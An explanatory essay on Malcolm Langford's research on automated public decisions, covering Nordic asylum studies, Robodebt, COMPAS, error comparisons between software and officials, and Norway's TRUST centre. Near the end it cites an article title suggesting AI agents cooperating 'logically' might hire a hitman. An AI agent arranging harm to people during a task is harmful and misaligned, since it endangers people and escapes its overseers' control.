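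According to NordForsk's summary of the results, *Nordic Refugee Determination*, the identity of the decision-maker, the political climate and gender seemed to matter less in the Nordic countries than elsewhere. Decisions within each Nordic country were also more consistent than in the other countries studied. The researchers suggest that specialised panels even out individual differences because several people decide the same case. Consistent decisions can still be wrong, since panel members can all share a mistaken belief about a country. The consistency within each country also makes it harder to attribute the gaps between the three countries to which official happened to decide a case.

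The team also trained neural networks to predict outcomes from the text of a case, and NordForsk calls the result the best-performing model of its kind so far. The researchers adapted a technique from image recognition to produce heatmaps of the words that most influenced a prediction. These words help explain the model's behaviour but may not reflect the official's reasons. If officials describe weak claims in a certain tone, the model can learn to predict outcomes well from that tone without using the evidence.

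A successor project will test AI tools for asylum decisions on almost a million cases from the Nordic and Baltic countries, according to NordForsk's *Trustworthy AI in Public Decision Making (NordAId)*. The Norwegian files can be included only if the university has postponed deleting them or collects them again.

### Teaching law students to program

Langford also brought code into his teaching through the Digital Lawyer project and the Centre of Experiential Legal Learning (CELL), where students learn law partly by practising it. He won teaching prizes in 2019 and 2020 and was named a *merittert underviser*, a formal status for distinguished teachers, in 2021, according to press reports on his University of Oslo publication list. Singapore Management University also credits him with prizes for his work on international adjudication.

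In June 2022 Langford, Weitzenboeck and others proposed a privacy policy for learning analytics (using data about students to improve teaching) at Oslo. Langford also sat on an expert group that wrote a report on the same subject for the Ministry of Education.

In 2019 law students at Oslo took a programming boot camp and then built a program for inheritance law. A regular programming course followed in 2021, and the magazine *Juristen* announced it with a quotation saying that lawyers need deeper competence. Inheritance law suits beginners because much of it consists of fixed shares for spouses and children, which a student can write as if-then rules. Ambiguous wills are harder, because the student must decide whether to write another rule or send the case to a person.

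## Automated decisions by the state and trust in AI

Governments have had to choose which cases to leave to a person ever since they began turning benefit law into software. *Taming the Digital Leviathan* (Langford, 2020) begins with the history of these rule-based systems. Norway was already using fully automated decisions to calculate housing benefits in 1972. In the 1980s, Marek Sergot and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act into an ordered set of questions that led the user to the legal result. Work on such systems slowed in the 1990s because the law was complicated and agencies lacked money and digital platforms. Machine learning and online services then revived interest in automation, and human-rights lawyers reacted mostly with alarm. Langford thought their criticisms should be considered fully but wanted better evidence for them.

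### Alston's warning about digital welfare

The best-known warning came from Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, who reported in late 2019 that the world was "stumbling zombie-like into a digital welfare dystopia". Governments, often working with private companies, were using software to decide who qualifies for benefits, calculate payments, look for fraud and score claimants by risk.

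Alston's first complaint was inaccuracy. Langford cites figures from Alston's report that 1,132 eligibility errors in Ontario affected US$101 million in payments, and that Australia automatically issued half a million flawed debt notices worth US$0.85 billion. The two figures count different things. Australia's averages about US$1,700 a notice, a plausible debt for one person, but Ontario's averages almost US$90,000 an error, so each "error" was probably a software fault that affected many people's payments. Neither figure shows how many automated decisions were correct, or how often officials made mistakes before automation.

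Alston also thought that the software did not account for inequality, poverty and racism. A risk score predicts what one person will do from how a larger group has behaved, and a claimant can hardly contest the score if the agency keeps the calculation secret. His broadest charge was that software made political goals look neutral when governments already wanted to cut welfare budgets, reduce the number of beneficiaries or punish claimants more. He argued that digital welfare opens individuals to the state's scrutiny, although the state is supposed to be accountable to them.

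Langford agreed with much of this last charge. He cited Carolyn Miller, who argued in 1978 that people come to see technology as more objective than other ways of understanding the world. An agency might buy software to save time and end up judging its whole welfare system by how much time it saves. Langford also pointed out that others had raised concerns before Alston. Carol Harlow and Richard Rawlings, for instance, had warned that automation could leave people without reasons for decisions and officials without discretion.

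### Automation in the courts

Scholars had similar worries about the right to a fair trial. Langford was also working on digital courts in practice, through his report on Croatia. The Netherlands offered an online service for divorce and housing disputes until 2017. In the United States, many courts use the COMPAS program at sentencing to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

Langford described the research on COMPAS as divided, with some evidence that the program discriminates against African-American defendants by using background data. A program can do this without information about race. If it relies on past arrests, for example, and the police arrest black people more often for the same conduct, black defendants will get higher risk scores.

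Critics also doubted that software could handle the peculiarities of individual cases, and feared that governments would simplify the law to suit the software. A company's intellectual property rights might keep its algorithm secret, so a litigant wouldn't learn the reasons for a decision. A party who could afford to predict or game an automated court would have an advantage over one who couldn't. The loss of reasons is especially awkward for Langford, because his 2015 argument for judicial review depends heavily on making officials explain themselves.

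### Langford's three questions

Langford asked whether the critics were looking at the whole technological system or only at the software. A welfare state without computers also has forms, lists, ranks of officials and rules that they apply mechanically, and it has long used them to watch and exclude people as well as to support them. The UN committee's general comment on social security makes access to a "system" the first element of the right. Langford warned that critics who concentrate on the digital part may romanticise a humane state that never existed. He wanted them to ask whether software worsens or reduces the old abuses.

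This is a useful correction, but it makes responsibility harder to assign. When programmers, managers, caseworkers and statutes all shape a decision, each person involved can blame the others or the law. A human-rights lawyer still has to say who must answer for a wrong refusal, and Langford's essay gives little help with that.

Langford warned against using only the scandals as evidence. Ontario's errors were clear in 2015, but he had difficulty finding the same problem in the auditor general's later reports, and asked whether the government had fixed it after an experimental phase. His difficulty finding it is weak evidence of a fix, because the auditors may have moved on to other subjects. Even a complete fix would not have helped people who needed the money in 2015.

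Langford makes a stronger case in his wider point about evidence, where he argued for minimising danger "regardless of whether its origin is machine or human". Critics call machine learning a "black box" because no one can see how it reaches an answer, but officials and judges also have hidden biases and can be lazy, arbitrary or mistaken. A fair test of the software should therefore compare its error rate with that of the people it replaces.

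The last question was how to regulate automated decisions. Alston wanted a legal basis for digital welfare, help for people who cannot use it, a non-digital alternative, limits on the use of data, democratic control over policy, and accountability for companies as well as the state. Langford interpreted these demands as a Pareto standard, under which a change is acceptable only if it makes nobody worse off.

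Langford doubted that such safeguards would be enough without digital tools for claimants. Australian advocacy groups had fought the debt notices with a website that automated complaints and helped people organise. JustBot, a European app, helped people apply to the European Court of Human Rights and could help them avoid summary rejection. Most legal technology is not aimed at the public interest, so the market seldom produces such tools. Langford therefore called for public and private investment in them.

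Langford's 2021 chapter, *Alston and Artificial Intelligence*, traces Alston's interest in automation to his work on extrajudicial killings and basic income, according to its abstract. Langford questioned Alston's "bright-line distinctions between emancipation and repression", which extends the essay's point that the same administration can do both. An agency might use the same benefits database to find people who never claimed what they were owed and to look for fraud.

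### When fewer errors leave some people worse off

Minimising danger and making nobody worse off can require opposite decisions. Suppose officials get 8,000 of 100,000 benefit cases wrong, while software gets 5,000 of the same cases wrong, including 2,000 that the officials decided correctly.

| | Software right | Software wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials right | 90,000 | 2,000 | 92,000 |
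| Officials wrong | 5,000 | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| Total | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |

The software corrects 5,000 mistakes and makes 2,000 new ones, so total errors fall by 3,000. Someone who only counts errors would adopt it. The Pareto standard rules it out if any of the 2,000 people affected by the new mistakes are worse off. But a strict Pareto standard would also rule out most retraining of officials, since a new course will lead some of them to make new mistakes. The standard keeps existing errors in place, including the 5,000 that the software would have corrected.

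An error count does not show how much harm the errors do. Suppose the officials' 8,000 errors were 2,000 wrongful refusals and 6,000 payments to people who did not qualify, while the software's 5,000 were 4,000 wrongful refusals and 1,000 such payments. The software would make 3,000 fewer errors but wrongly refuse twice as many people money they may need for rent. Langford wrote of minimising danger, which allows refusals to be given more weight, but he did not say how much.

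A cheap and quick appeal would bring the two standards closer. If all 2,000 newly wronged people could get a caseworker to reverse the decision within days, few would lose much and the 5,000 corrections would remain. This is a good argument for Langford's tools for claimants, but it depends on people knowing the decision was wrong, and many will assume the computer is right.

### What went wrong in Robodebt

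The Australian debt notices came from a scheme later known as Robodebt, which used very simple software. The software spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported to the welfare agency. Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose their job and properly claim benefits in the second half. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The agency expected people to disprove such debts themselves, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

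A royal commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that in 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department had doubted that the legislation allowed the government to calculate debts by averaging.

These findings support Langford's advice to look at the whole system. Officials had chosen an unlawful rule and then made claimants disprove the resulting debts. The software did the arithmetic correctly, and a clerk applying the same rule with a calculator would have produced the same false debts. The findings also show that accuracy has to be measured against the law, because software that applies an unlawful rule perfectly makes no errors by the agency's own standard.

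But Alston's warning also seems more justified in hindsight. The agency could hardly have sent half a million notices if a caseworker had checked each one, so automation turned a bad rule into a national scandal. The government also promoted the scheme as a way to save money, which fits his charge about political cover.

Digital tools such as the complaints website can bring complainants together, but in this case the complainants also needed a court that could rule on the debt. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the Federal Court declared by consent that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The government announced refunds in May 2020.

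### Asking whether to automate at all

Direct responses to Langford's essay are rare. Shubha Ghosh reviewed it in April 2023 for Jotwell, an online journal in which scholars recommend work they like, so praise there is weak evidence of the essay's merit. Ghosh paired it with an essay by Daragh Murray of the University of Essex and described one of the two authors, evidently Langford, as sceptical of human-rights law and its "potentially luddite tendencies". This overstates the disagreement, because Langford was criticising how human-rights lawyers argue about technology and wanted them to build more technology.

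The comparison with Murray is more useful. Murray argued that before a state deploys AI, it should explain why it needs the system and what alternatives it has. For example, police who want to use facial recognition to find people with outstanding warrants could first visit those people's homes or contact their families. Murray also separated tools that continue what the police already do from those that greatly expand police power, and counted savings in favour of only the first kind.

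Langford's comparison of human and machine error applies once an agency has a task and two ways of doing it, so it cannot show that the agency should be doing the task. Murray's questions might have stopped Robodebt earlier, because an honest answer about alternatives would have included asking employers for fortnightly pay records. But the questions depend on agencies answering honestly, and the department already had legal doubts that it did not act on.

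### The Norwegian Centre for Trustworthy AI

At TRUST, Langford now works with the kinds of agencies he wrote about. TRUST was one of six centres chosen from 50 applications on 11 June 2025, and each receives up to 200 million Norwegian kroner over five years, according to the Research Council of Norway's *The Norwegian government's billion-kroner investment*. The University of Oslo leads TRUST with the research institute SINTEF and the Norwegian Computing Center. TRUST's host, dScience, is in the university's Faculty of Mathematics and Natural Sciences, according to the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI).

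The centre's researchers want to make AI more accurate, interpretable, inclusive and fair, and plan to test their results in areas such as health care, transport and public administration. Norwegian Computing Center's *The Norwegian Centre for Trustworthy AI* gives the project period as 2025–2030 and lists 77 partners besides the three leading institutions. *HISP Centre researchers are part of new Norwegian national centre* (2025), from the Oslo health-data project DHIS2, gives 77 as the total including those three and says work was due to start in early 2026. It also calls the computer scientist Geir Kjetil Sandve a co-director, which suggests that the centre has several co-directors working under Arnoldo Frigessi, not a joint head.

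The centre's partners include the welfare agency NAV, the tax administration, the immigration directorate, the police directorate and the courts administration. They can give researchers access to real decisions and to the human error rates that Langford found missing from the debate in 2020. They also have an interest in what the researchers conclude about their systems, so the centre will be more convincing if it publishes results that embarrass them.

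### Calibrated trust

Langford distinguished trust from trustworthiness in *Tillit til kunstig intelligens*, a half-hour talk at Oslo Science Park on 13 November 2025 (programme in Sen, 2025). His slides treat trustworthiness as a normative concept that depends on standards, and trust as an empirical one that surveys can measure. People who trust a system more than it deserves are harmed by its mistakes, and people who trust it less miss out on its benefits. Langford calls the goal calibrated trust, in which trust equals trustworthiness. A terrible system that everyone rightly distrusted would meet that goal, but Langford adds that trustworthiness itself should rise.

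Calibrating trust is hard because the same system can be more reliable in some cases than in others. Suppose 1,000 of the benefits software's 5,000 errors occur among 80,000 people with steady salaries, and the other 4,000 among 20,000 people with irregular work. The error rate is 5% overall, but just over 1% for the first group and 20% for the second. A caseworker who knows only the overall rate will check too many of the salaried cases and too few of the others.

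Langford's slides give TRUST's definition of trustworthy AI as seven criteria:

- accurate;
- interpretable;
- aligned and inclusive;
- safe;
- sustainable;
- democratic and well-governed;
- able to achieve all this at scale.

For comparison, he listed the seven requirements that an EU expert group published in 2019. The EU list explicitly includes privacy, accountability and human oversight, while TRUST leaves them to broader terms such as "well-governed". TRUST adds scale, which matters to an agency with millions of cases. Lists like these make it difficult to say when trust matches trustworthiness. If one program is more accurate and another is easier to interpret, someone has to decide which deserves more trust, and a claimant who wants reasons may choose differently from a finance ministry.

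### Rules that come too early or too late

The slides present law as one way to secure trust, alongside morality, markets, democratic processes and reputation. Law can impose sanctions or require reasons, which resemble the enforceability and answerability in Langford's 2015 article. It can apply before a system is in use or after it has caused harm. Lawmakers can regulate a system from outside or have requirements built into it.

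Langford discussed the timing of regulation in terms of the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. Lawmakers can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and agencies have built their work around it, and changing it is expensive. For example, a welfare agency that has dismissed its caseworkers can't quickly return to deciding cases by hand.

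Langford proposes anticipatory governance, which he divides into foresight, experimenting and integrating. Officials in a benefits agency might first work out which claimants a new system could harm. They could then run it on a limited number of cases while people still made the decisions, and build what they learned into the rules and the software. A trial like this would have quickly exposed the problem with Robodebt's averaging, if someone had compared the debts with actual payslips. It would help less with harms that appear only after years of use, such as officials losing the skill to spot a wrong answer.

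The ordinary process can be slow, as it has been for Norway's own AI law. The government sent a draft act to implement the EU AI Act out for consultation on 30 June 2025 and received almost 150 responses. More than a year later, the work was still under way and behind schedule, according to *The EU AI Act*, a guide for asset managers by the Norwegian law firm BAHR. The EU's transparency duties, which applied across the EU from 2 August 2026, already affected Norwegian firms whose systems produced output used in the EU.

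Meanwhile the technology had moved on to AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Forskning.no's *Samarbeider KI-agenter logisk, kan de finne på å bestille en leiemorder* ("If AI agents cooperate logically, they might hire a hitman", 2026) discusses these agents. The University of Oslo produced and paid for the article, which describes TRUST's aim as agents that are reliable, ethically reflective, green and responsible, and that people can check down to the smallest detail. It names Langford as a member of the leadership group, but these are the centre's aims, not a statement of his own views.

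Checking every detail would matter a great deal in a welfare agency. An AI agent might collect a claimant's records, work out their income, apply the statute and send them a letter. If a case takes ten steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, with independent errors, about one case in ten will contain a mistake.
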